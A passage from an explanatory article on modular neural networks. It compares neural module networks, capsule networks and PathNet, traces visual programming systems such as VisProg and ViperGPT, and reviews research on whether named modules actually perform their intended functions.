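# Modular neural networks: neural module networks, capsule networks, PathNet, and whether their parts can be analysed separately

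## What a module is in a neural network

A modular neural network is one that its designers have divided into parts, called modules, which pass outputs to one another. Most networks are not divided this way. Training adjusts one large set of numbers together, and no part of it has a separate function. The modular idea goes back at least to the 1980s. People have pursued it because separate modules might keep one task from interfering with another, a working module might be reusable elsewhere, and running only some of the modules takes less computation. They also hope to be able to understand such a network one module at a time.

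Three designs from the 2010s used modules in different ways. Neural module networks assemble their modules into a small program for each question. Capsule networks group neurons into units meant to represent objects and their parts. PathNet searches for good routes through a pool of modules. Many of today's large language models also contain parallel sub-networks, only a few of which run at a time.

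### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights, b is the list of constants and f is the simple function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training is over. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, which depend on the input. A neuron is one entry of h, along with the weights that produce it.

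The weights usually start out random. Training runs examples through the network and scores its answers with a single number, the loss, which is high when the answers are bad. It then uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss would change if a given weight increased slightly, and does this for every weight. Together, these rates are called the gradient. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process, often millions of times.

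End-to-end training adjusts all the parts at once, using only the error of the final answer. Nobody specifies what a part in the middle should compute, so it can learn any computation that reduces this error, including one that the designer intended for the part next to it.

### Modules, interfaces and routers

A module is a part of a network with its own parameters and a defined input and output. The values that pass from one module to the next are the interface between them. Many modular networks also have a router, which selects the modules that a given input or task will use, or sets how strongly each one contributes. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a system that has to produce dialogue in Swahili. The router could select one module for dialogue and another for Swahili, and the activations passed from one to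 the other would be the interface.

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the general scheme as f(x) = g(r(x)), where r selects modules for the input x and g combines their outputs.

The description so far covers only structural modularity, which is how the architecture or wiring divides a network. Functional modularity is a division in which different parts carry out different computations, however the network is wired.

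Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built about the simplest network in which structural and functional modularity can differ. It has two boxes of 100 neurons each, densely wired inside, with an adjustable number of connections between them. Each box receives its own picture of a handwritten digit. The network must name one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). An engineer would have each box read its own digit and send the other box a single bit for whether that digit is odd or even.

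Training arrived at something like the engineer's division of labour only when there were very few connections between the boxes. With even a moderate number, the boxes became "functionally entangled", meaning that both helped to recognise both digits. A common score for structural modularity, Q, measures how much more connections cluster inside the boxes than they would in a random wiring. For two equal boxes, Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that exist, so Q ranges from 0 to 0.5. At Q = 0.35, where p is about 18%, Béna and Goodman found networks with little or no specialisation. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to increase only when p fell below about 1%.

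A later version, Béna and Goodman (2025), *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used boxes of 25 neurons and some different measures. Specialisation was still weak in networks with Q above 0.4. These are toy networks, so they don't show how often a large model behaves this way. But the set-up favoured specialisation, since each box saw only its own digit and could learn about the other only through the cross-connections. If both boxes can take part in both jobs even under those conditions, drawing a network as two boxes is poor evidence that it has two separate jobs.

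A network can also have functional divisions that don't appear in its architecture diagram. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a module as the subset of weights that performs a particular function. In ordinary image classifiers, which were not designed with separate modules, they found sets of weights that served a single class of image. Removing those weights sharply reduced accuracy on that class.

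### Four design choices

The survey by Pfeiffer and his co-authors sorts modular networks by four design choices. These are largely independent, so most combinations are possible.

One way modules differ is in how they compute. A module can be a copy of an entire model, a single layer, or an adapter, which is a small add-on between the layers of a large network whose own weights no longer change.

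Another is how the network selects its modules. Sometimes the designer knows in advance which modules a task needs, as in the Swahili case, and can fix the routing by hand. Otherwise the network has to learn a router, which can be hard, with each module either on or off, or soft, with every module contributing in proportion to a score. Hard routing is difficult to train by gradient descent because a tiny change to the router's parameters normally leaves the same modules on, so the loss does not change and the router's gradient is zero. Designers get around this with trial-and-error reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, or continuous approximations of the on-off choice. Soft routing avoids the problem, but every module runs on every input and every error adjusts all of them, which takes more computation and weakens the division between modules. The mixture-of-experts layers in language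 models usually combine the two approaches by running only the few modules with the highest scores and weighting their outputs by those scores.

Learned routing is also difficult because a task can usually be split into sub-tasks in more than one reasonable way, and the final error does not favour the split a person would have chosen. Ruder and colleagues call the problem "crucially under-constrained".

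Modular networks also differ in how they combine their modules' outputs. A network can add the outputs, with or without weights, feed one module's output into the next, or pass them all to another small network that learns how to combine them. Many designs select modules and combine their outputs in the same step, because the router's scores also serve as the weights in the sum.

The last choice is how to train the modules. A designer can train them all jointly from a random start, add them one at a time while freezing the weights of the older ones, or attach them to a network that has already been trained. This choice probably matters most for whether anyone can study the modules separately. When modules train together, work can shift from one to another throughout training, whereas a frozen module keeps the function it had.

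### Three architectures compared

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a system to answer questions about pictures, such as what colour a truck is. Some writers call this design "neural modular networks". Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, wanted a network that recognises an object from the way its parts fit together, even when another object overlaps it. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017), in *PathNet*, imagined one giant network that many users could train on many tasks. New tasks would reuse what the network had learned from old ones without erasing it.

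| | Neural module networks | Capsule networks | PathNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The module | A small network for one operation, such as finding dogs | A group of 8 or 16 neurons for one object or part | A small network, one of 10 or 20 in its layer |
| Selection | A grammatical parser reads the question and sets the layout | Soft weights, worked out afresh for each image | Evolutionary search for a hard on-off choice per task |
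| Combination | One module's output feeds the next | Weighted sum | Plain sum within each layer |
| Training | All modules jointly, end to end; the parser comes ready-made | All weights jointly, end to end | Gradient descent along the active pathway, which then freezes |

The word "module" means different things in these architectures. In a neural module network, the module for dogs searches a whole image and returns a map of where the dogs are, which is a complete step in answering a question and one that a person could check. A capsule is a much smaller unit. In the network that Sabour and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the lower capsule layer has 1,152 capsules, each of which outputs eight numbers about one small region of the image. There are only 32 types of capsule in this layer, and capsules of the same type share their weights across positions, so the capsules do not strictly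 have separate parameters. The layer above has ten capsules, one for each digit, and each outputs 16 numbers.

PathNet's modules have no intended meaning. Each is a slice of a layer that may or may not be useful for a task. Modules can be small. In the digit experiments of Fernando and colleagues, each had 20 neurons, slightly more than a digit capsule. But a PathNet module receives the summed output of the layer below, and it isn't tied to a particular object or place. A finding about one of these three kinds of module therefore may not apply to the others.

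### Layers and ensembles

An ordinary layer also has its own parameters and a defined input and output, so on a literal reading every deep network is modular. Salatiello accepts this, treating stacked layers as an implicit form of modularity. That seems too generous, and it fits poorly with the same review's definition, which requires strong connections within each subsystem and weak connections between subsystems. The neurons in a plain layer have no connections to one another, but each typically connects to every neuron in the next layer, which is close to the opposite of that definition. In a plain stack, every input also goes through every layer in the same order, so a router would have nothing to choose. The three architectures in the table add distinct units, within a layer or across a layout, whose contributions can differ from one input or task to the next.

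An ensemble also differs from a modular network because its members do not divide the work. It consists of several complete models, each trained on the whole task, and a final step averages their answers or takes a vote. Each member can be removed and studied alone, but no member uses another's output, so understanding one member means understanding a slightly worse version of the whole system, not one part of how it works. The distinction is less clear when the modules are themselves whole models, as the survey allows. If a router sends different inputs to different copies of a model, and the copies come to handle different kinds of case, the result is a modular network.

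### Lines on the diagram

The parts on an architecture diagram may not be the parts that matter, though most of the evidence for this comes from networks that nobody designed to be modular. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to work out the algorithms that trained networks run, and finds that the obvious components are poor units of study. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Whole layers appear to be too coarse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the same problem and looks for units in the parameters that need not correspond to neurons, heads or layers.

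Designers intend modules to have different jobs, but dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that they will. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, point out that a modular network can still hold its information in a redundant or entangled form. They make the modules compete for inputs during training because they do not expect the architecture to produce useful roles by itself. Andreas and colleagues give their modules names like "cat" and "and", but describe those names as "a notational convenience". Nothing in the design makes the "cat" module detect cats, so if it does, it learned to do so through end-to-end training. A diagram of the network shows the divisions the designer intended, and whether the computation is divided in the same way remains to be established for each kind of module.

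## How neural module networks assemble a program

A neural module network builds a new network for each question from a stock of small networks called modules, and the result resembles a short computer program. Andreas and colleagues designed it to answer questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering. "What colour is the truck?" and "Where is the truck?" both require finding the truck, so both programs can use the same module for that step.

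### From a question to a layout

The program, called the layout, specifies which modules run and in what order. Andreas and colleagues first ran each question through the Stanford Parser, an existing tool that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. They then used their own rules to keep the words connected to the question word, drop words like "the", and write the rest as a nested expression. The question about the truck's colour becomes `color(truck)`, and a question asking whether any circle has a square beside it becomes `is(circle, next-to(square))`.

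The shape of the expression determines the type of each module. Words with nothing nested inside them, like "truck", become attend modules. Words in the middle become re-attend modules if they have one input and combine modules if they have two. The outermost word becomes a measure module for a yes/no question and a classify module for any other. The layout doesn't depend on the picture, so the same question always gets the same one.

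| Module type | Input | Output | Intended job of one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | Image | Attention map | `attend[dog]` marks the dogs |
| re-attend | Attention map | Attention map | `re-attend[above]` moves the marked area upwards |
| combine | Two attention maps | Attention map | `combine[and]` keeps what both maps mark |
| classify | Image and attention map | Probability of each answer | `classify[color]` gives the colour of the marked area |
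| measure | Attention map | Probability of each answer | `measure[is]` gives "yes" if anything is marked |

Each module type has many instances with their own weights, so `attend[dog]` and `attend[truck]` are different modules. The training questions for a large collection of photographs used 1,995 instances, combined into 66,549 layouts. No layout had more than four modules, since most of the questions were simple. To test longer programs, Andreas and colleagues made a data set called SHAPES, with yes/no questions about coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. Its questions needed only eight instances, in layouts of up to six modules.

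### Attention maps as the interface

An attention map is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the picture, with high numbers in the regions that matter. The attend, re-attend and combine modules all output attention maps, and every module that takes another module's output takes a map. Any of the three can therefore feed any of these modules, so the layout rules can nest modules as deeply as a question requires.

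A map can also hold quite different partial answers. Andre He's tutorial, *Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering*, gives the examples of an object, such as a dog, and an area, such as the space next to it. The numbers in a map need not add up to a fixed total, so two dogs can produce about twice as much attention as one, and a measure module can count them without using the image. A classify module multiplies the image by the map, which blanks out everything outside the marked area. Andre He points out that training therefore favours maps that select the relevant objects.

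People can also read the maps by laying them over the picture, which is a large part of why module networks got a reputation for being interpretable. It helps that a map has only one number per region, which leaves little room for information about colour or texture that a person looking at the map would miss.

### A worked question

One of the examples in the original paper is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" Its layout is:

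`measure[is](combine[and](re-attend[above](attend[circle]), attend[red]))`

The network evaluates this from the inside out. Suppose the picture is a three-by-three grid with a red square in the middle of the top row, a blue circle directly below it, and a red triangle in the bottom left corner. With made-up attention values, the modules might output these maps:

| Module | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
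|---|---|---|---|
| `attend[circle]` | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| `re-attend[above]` | 0.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| `attend[red]` | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.0, 0.0 |
| `combine[and]` | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

In this toy version, `re-attend[above]` moves every value up one row, and `combine[and]` keeps the smaller of the two values in each cell. The real modules have to learn operations like these. The last map has a single high value, 0.8, in the cell with the red square, so `measure[is]` gives "yes" a high probability. If the red square were in the bottom right corner instead, every value in the last map would be zero and the answer would be "no", even though the picture would still contain a circle and two red shapes.

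Training compares only the final "yes" or "no" with the correct answer. The network would also get this question right if `attend[circle]` marked the cell above each circle and `re-attend[above]` passed its input on unchanged. Using the same modules for other questions discourages this. For example, an `attend[circle]` that marked the wrong cell would give wrong answers to "Is there a red circle?". This works only if the training questions combine the modules in enough different ways.

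On SHAPES, Andreas and colleagues reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for an earlier network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy was lower on photographs, where the complete system scored 54.8%. This system averaged the module network's answer with that of a recurrent network, which processes the whole question word by word but never receives the picture. The recurrent network restores grammar that the parser discards (the answer to "What are flying?" should be "kites", not "kite") and supplies plausible guesses, such as brown for the colour of a bear. The module network alone scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a published system that used only the question. So for photographs, someone who read the layout and inspected every map would still have missed a good part of how the system reached its answers.

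### Learning the layout

The parser was a weak point. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and found that it handled 80–90% of the questions about simple properties correctly but did worse on complicated ones. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to `be(people, likely)`.

*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the parser with a learned layout policy, a recurrent network that reads the question and outputs module names one at a time. The names are in reverse Polish notation, where each operation comes after its inputs, so the worked question would become `find`, `relocate`, `find`, `and`, `exist`. At each position the policy assigns every module a probability, and the probability of a layout is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

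Choosing a layout is hard routing, so the policy learns by trial and error. The policy samples a layout *l* for the question *q*, the assembled network answers, and training uses the loss *L* to estimate the gradient as

(*L* − *b*) ∇log *p*(*l* | *q*) + ∇*L*

where *b* is a running average of recent losses. The first term makes a layout more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. The second is the ordinary gradient, which adjusts the modules.

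Learning layouts and modules together from scratch is hard, because even a good layout gets bad results while the modules are untrained, and the modules cannot learn their jobs while the layouts are random. Hu and colleagues tried it on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects with long synthetic questions. Learning from answers alone gave 69.0% accuracy, barely ahead of the 68.5% of a network without modules. CLEVR also supplies the program behind each question, and they used hand-written rules to convert these programs into "expert" layouts. A policy that first learned to imitate the expert layouts reached 78.9%, and further training by trial and error raised this to 83.7%. The original module design scored 72.1% with the same expert layouts. The new system could answer questions without a parser, but it still needed layouts supplied during training to get good results.

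The modules also changed. A single find module replaced the separate instances for "red" and "circle", and it received a weighted average of the words in the question. Because the weights were learned, a module could receive words that belonged to another step. In one published example, a find module that should have located a "metallic red thing" also gave weight to the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that the network could use this to focus on the left half of the picture, because the next module would look to the right of whatever was found. This shortcut is sensible, but it means that the find module was doing part of the next module's task.

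### Soft selection with a memory stack

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that runs all of its modules at every step, instead of choosing one, and averages their results using weights that a controller computes from the question. This soft routing allows ordinary gradient descent to train the whole network.

A layout can branch, so the network needs to store intermediate maps. In the worked question, it has to keep the map of the area above the circles while it looks for red shapes. The 2018 network stores its maps on a stack, where each module takes its inputs off the top and puts its output back on top. One find step adds a map of the circles. A transform step replaces it with a map of the area above them, another find step adds a map of the red shapes, and an "and" step removes both maps and adds their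 overlap. To keep the stack differentiable, the network marks the top with a list of weights *p*, with nearly all the weight on one position. Writing a map *z* changes each stored map *A*ᵢ to *A*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *zp*ᵢ, and reading returns the sum of the *A*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

This version can learn from questions, pictures and answers alone. It scored 93.0% on CLEVR without expert layouts and 96.5% with them, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with nearly 15 for the 2017 system. Soft routing can blend modules, but the trained controller put over 98% of the weight on one module on average, even without expert layouts. Forcing it to choose a single module at each step lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.0%, so the small remaining weights contributed slightly to accuracy.

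### A stricter interface

Other module networks had gained accuracy by having their modules pass one another large blocks of features instead of attention maps, but people cannot read these features by laying them over a picture. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) returned to attention maps and reached 99.1% on CLEVR, the best result at the time. The researchers trained the network on the correct program for every question and used an existing program generator for the test questions, so it depended heavily on layout supervision.

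In Mascharka and colleagues' design, every module that locates something must output a single map, and the next module must use it. Many networks of the time forced the attention values across a picture to add up to 1, so one car would get full attention but two cars would get half each. Mascharka and colleagues instead limited each value separately to between 0 and 1, which allows both cars full attention. They also replaced the learned "and" and "or" modules with fixed operations. In each cell, "and" takes the smaller of the two values and "or" takes the larger, as in the worked question above.

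The maps were useful for finding faults. The first version scored 98.7%, but its maps contained faint marks on the background. Later modules could ignore these marks because the background contained no objects, so the marks didn't add to the error in the final answer and training didn't remove them. Mascharka and colleagues added a small penalty on attention and doubled the resolution of the grid in each direction to help the network separate objects that were close together.

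They then checked how often the marked regions were centred on the right objects. With the penalty, precision (the share of marked regions that were right) rose from 0.41 to 0.90, while accuracy on the questions fell from 98.7% to 98.5%. The finer grid raised precision to 0.98 and accuracy to 99.1%. Because the penalty more than doubled precision but barely changed accuracy, a high score on the questions is weak evidence that the maps inside the network mark the right objects.

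The transparency is also limited, because modules that identify a property such as shape, or compare two properties, output a block of features again. Mascharka and colleagues reasonably argue that this does no harm, since a question like "what shape?" has no region to highlight, but the last steps of many programs remain unreadable.

### Whether people could follow the program

Papers on module networks often called them interpretable without testing whether people could interpret them. In 2018, Hu and colleagues ran two studies with human evaluators to compare their stack network with MAC, which also works in steps and produces attention maps at each step but has no separate modules.

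In the first study, evaluators saw the intermediate steps and rated how clearly they understood them, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). The stack network averaged 3.47 when trained with expert layouts and 3.33 without them. MAC averaged 2.46.

In the second, evaluators saw the same kind of display without the final answer and predicted whether the network had answered correctly. The network was right on half the examples, so guessing would score 50%.

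| Network | Clarity rating (1–4) | Correct predictions of success or failure | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack network, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The network that people rated clearest was also the one whose failures they predicted least accurately, possibly no better than by guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on expert layouts taught it to produce a program that looked intuitive but did not match how it solved the problem.

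Hu and colleagues conclude that their model is more interpretable than MAC. The clarity ratings support this, but people's predictions of whether the answer would be right support it only weakly. The widths of the intervals correspond to about 200 judgements per network, too few to distinguish 62.5% from 56.5% with any confidence. Even in the best result, people who had watched every step predicted wrongly more than a third of the time.

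### Language models that write the program

By the early 2020s most work on visual questions had moved to single networks trained end to end. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, blame the decline of module networks on parsers that needed tuning by hand, learned layouts that needed expensive supervision or difficult trial-and-error training, and joint training that often failed to divide the labour between modules as intended. Large language models offered a way around all these problems because they could already write programs, and good vision models were available to serve as modules.

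Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, gave the language model GPT-3 a few instructions paired with hand-written programs, then had it write a program for a new instruction. Their system, VisProg, had 20 modules, among them an object detector, a face detector, an image generator and ordinary functions for cropping and counting. None were trained further. To decide whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, the program locates the people, crops the picture to one side of them, and uses a question-answering model to check whether the crop contains a small truck. VisProg scored 2.7 points higher on such questions than the same question-answering model did when given the whole question at once. VisProg also prints the input and output of every step, so users can find the step that went wrong.

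ViperGPT went further and had a language model write ordinary Python. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, it writes a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. For the question about the red shape above a circle, a similar program could find the circles and the red shapes and compare their heights, with a line of arithmetic replacing the re-attend module.

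Surís and colleagues write that this "guarantees faithfulness by construction". That is true of the arithmetic and the order of the steps, but not of the detector. The detector's function stays the same because its developers trained it to find objects before ViperGPT existed and ViperGPT never adjusts it, but it can still miss a muffin. Some programs also leave most of the processing to their modules. To pick out a drink with zero alcohol, ViperGPT uses one large model to identify each drink and another to determine whether that drink contains alcohol. Each answer comes from a network that nobody has divided into readable steps.

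ViperGPT was also less accurate than the best systems trained on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs. It scored 48.1%, while those systems reached up to 72.1%. BLIP-2, the vision model ViperGPT used for simple questions, scored 44.7%.

### Tools and coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Later work has changed other parts of the design. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) describes a system that first solves problems with basic tools, then turns recurring patterns in its solutions into new functions and adds them to its stock of modules. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) partly returns to joint training by converting a VisProg program into a probabilistic graph through which gradients can flow, so that correct final answers can be used to train the individual steps. This could make the steps more accurate, but it could also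 make it unclear again which module does what.

Like the 2015 design, VisProg and ViperGPT fix the whole program before any module runs. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this restriction by giving the same model the same vision tools in several ways and averaging its accuracy over 20 tests of spatial reasoning. The model scored 53.4% without tools, 55.2% when it wrote one complete program in advance, and 56.7% when it called tools one at a time through fixed commands. It scored highest, 59.9%, when it wrote code step by step and looked at each result before continuing. This was a gain of 6.5 points over using no tools, compared with 1.8 points for the program written in advance.

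Separate tools also make it easy to see what each contributes. In a test with a smaller model, Cho and colleagues removed the tools for outlining objects and estimating depth but kept the step-by-step coding. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to 51.4%. The model with no tools scored 48.7%.

The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes programs of this kind as a "glass-box" view of how a model solves a problem, in which each line is a step that people can verify. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *S-Agent 2.0*. When they examined SpatialClaw's runs, they found that the tools had usually returned the right measurements and that the failures came afterwards. Sometimes the model reversed the direction of a rotation it had measured correctly, and sometimes it did not use a measurement and judged from the pictures instead.

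In the original module networks for SHAPES, information about the picture could reach the answer only through the maps. A modern agent, meaning a language model that acts in repeated steps, can usually look at the picture directly, so its answer may not depend on its program, even when the program is correct and readable. The kind of agent in *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) is an exception, because it accepts only text and relies on outside vision tools for everything it learns about an image.

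Gong and colleagues responded by changing the interface so that their tools return each measurement with a sentence explaining it in ordinary spatial terms, such as which object is to the left of which. On MMSI-Bench, a test of reasoning across several views of a scene, the tools raised one model's score by 13.9 points to 66.5% and a stronger model's by 11.2 points to 74.1%. GPT-6 scored 71.0% with no tools. Separate perception modules still help, but their advantage over single large networks is shrinking as those networks improve.

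The original design is now mostly a precursor to later systems. *Task-Adaptive Grounded 3D-Programmers Using 2D VLMs* (2026) credits it with pioneering visual programming, and *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) counts VisProg and ViperGPT as recent progress in neural module networks. VisProg and ViperGPT keep the layout but do not train all the modules together from the answers in the hope that each will learn the job it is named for. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) tested a new modular network on unfamiliar combinations of objects. They left neural module networks out of the comparison because earlier work had found that these generalise well on that test only when people supply both the layout and the way each module receives its words.

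## Whether named modules do what their names say

Each module in a layout is named for the operation it is supposed to perform. Module-wise faithfulness is the degree to which the module's output matches that operation. If `find[dogs]` marks every dog in a picture and nothing else, it is faithful on that picture. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues introduced the term in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) because researchers in most earlier papers had judged modules by looking over a few examples.

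A correct answer doesn't show that the modules are faithful, and neither does a correct layout. One of their examples is the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In one example, a module network correctly judged a statement about a picture to be false, but its `find[dogs]` module had missed one of the dogs. The module had apparently taken over part of the filter module's job. Conversely, if a parser writes `find[cats]` by mistake, the module may mark the cats perfectly and the answer will still be wrong.

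### Scoring each module

Subramanian and colleagues used two data sets. In NLVR2, a network reads a sentence about a pair of photographs and decides whether the sentence is true. In DROP, it answers questions about a paragraph, many of them involving counting, sorting or arithmetic. For NLVR2, the researchers gave the network the correct ("gold") program for every sentence, including which words each module should receive. The DROP network learned to write its own programs, but the researchers supplied gold programs when scoring faithfulness so that parsing errors would not count against the modules. People marked the correct output of each module for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP examples.

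For the photographs, an object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability. A module selects the boxes with a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches a human-drawn box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match, recall is the share of human-drawn boxes that the module found, and the score is

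F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are three dogs and `find[dogs]` selects two boxes, one on a dog and one on a bush, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. The detector sometimes proposes no suitable box for an object, so even perfect modules would average an F1 of 0.89.

For text, a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage. The error is

*I* = −Σᵢ log *P*ᵢ

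where *P*ᵢ is the total probability on the words of the *i*-th correct phrase. Lower is better, but a perfect module doesn't always score zero. The probabilities add up to 1, so a module that should mark four phrases can do no better than a quarter on each, which gives an error of about 5.5 with natural logarithms. The error is therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions and says little about how close any of them is to perfect.

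### High accuracy with unfaithful modules

All the module networks for NLVR2 were built on LXMERT, a large network that processes images and text together. They differed in their count module and in how they were trained.

| Network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
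| Count with overlap correction | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| Best possible with these boxes | – | 0.89 |

The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. It used correct layouts supplied by people, and its answers were nearly as good as LXMERT's, but its modules mostly did not perform the functions they were named for. The best combination of remedies raised faithfulness to 0.47, only about half of what was possible, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

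These averages depend on the scoring method. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the boxes before calculating F1, the same two networks scored 0.11 and 0.38. When they scored each use of a module separately, the networks scored 0.39 and 0.55. The second network did better under both methods, but the gap was 0.27 under the first and 0.16 under the second. An F1 of 0.11 does not mean that a module was right 11% of the time.

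The improvement was also uneven. The score for `find` rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the score for `relocate`, which should move from an object to something related to it, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Even in the best network, `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71 but the module for safety pins averaged only 0.05. Some of this variation comes from the scoring, because it is hard to draw a box around small objects or things like water and grass.

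### How work moves between modules

Subramanian and colleagues trace the problem to three causes, one of which is that a module can be powerful enough to do another module's task. The flexible count module receives the find module's probabilities along with visual features of the boxes, so it can learn to recognise objects without relying on find. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but count still produced the right number, three. Because the answer was right, there was little training signal to correct find.

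The remedy is a weaker count module. The simplest version has no parameters and adds up the probabilities that earlier modules assign to the boxes, so the count can be right only if those probabilities are suitable. But it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object. A better version learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones, using fewer than 300 parameters and no visual features. It was as faithful as simple addition and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 2.8.

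Another cause is that the words a module receives can carry too much information about the rest of the sentence. LXMERT represents each word in the context of the whole sentence, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may also encode "red". `find[car]` can then learn to find only red cars, which makes `filter[red]` redundant. In one test the sentence mentioned llamas eating, and `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none of them was eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out every word that a module was not supposed to receive, `find[llamas]` selected the llamas correctly. On its own, this change raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, the largest loss of accuracy relative to the gain in faithfulness of any of the remedies.

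A module also takes on extra work when the network has no module for a necessary step. To find the longest touchdown in a football game report, the program should first find all the touchdowns and then pick the one with the largest number. Without a module for picking the largest, the find module has to return only the longest touchdown, so it no longer finds touchdowns in general. The DROP network had a faithfulness error of 8.4 without modules for sorting and comparing, against 6.5 for a network that had them and also received supervision for some module outputs. Supplying a module for each basic step fixes the problem, but someone has to know the steps in advance.

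A catch-all module causes a related problem. The DROP network could include one called `extract-answer`, which reads the answer straight from the passage. Whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no practice. In networks trained without correct programs, removing it reduced the faithfulness error from 9.5 to 6.9, but the score for the answers also fell, from 63.5 to 60.8. (DROP scores answers by another F1, which measures how many words they share with the correct answer.)

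### Supervising the modules directly

A designer can also train some modules directly on the outputs they should produce. For the photographs, Subramanian and colleagues first trained the find and filter modules on GQA, whose images already had labelled objects. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. For DROP, they trained the modules that find numbers and dates on target outputs guessed using hand-written rules. The faithfulness error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

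The DROP result is encouraging because the supervision also improved a module that didn't receive it. The general find module's error fell from 13.7 to 7.6. Training a few modules to do specific jobs seems to restrict what the modules around them can do.

Labels for module outputs are expensive, though, and the review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes a trade-off in which supervision needs extra annotation and weaker modules have less capacity to learn. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) reduces the need for labels by training on pairs of questions that share a step and requiring the outputs for that step to agree. On DROP this lowered the faithfulness error from 46.3 to 13.0. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) uses full labels but withdraws them gradually. Early in training, a module's input is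 often the correct output of the previous step, and later it is mostly the previous module's actual output.

Modules do not always stray this far from their names. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* reports that when other researchers adapted a module network to outline the object a phrase refers to, its modules mostly did what their names say, though one had become a preprocessing step. One likely reason is that an outline provides much more information for training than a single "true" or "false".

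### Faithfulness and unfamiliar questions

If a module does only its own job, it should keep working in new programs. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways: with longer programs than in training, with more filters per program, and with two module types that had never appeared together. The faithful networks did no better than the others, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

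A network was trained on questions from the DROP dataset about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Supervising the module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

These results are hard to reconcile if faithfulness itself helps, but both experiments changed more than faithfulness. The supervised DROP network also got extra training signal on finding numbers, which the new questions required. On NLVR2, the faithful networks had deliberately weakened count modules, which may have outweighed any benefit from faithfulness.

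### Recombining familiar parts

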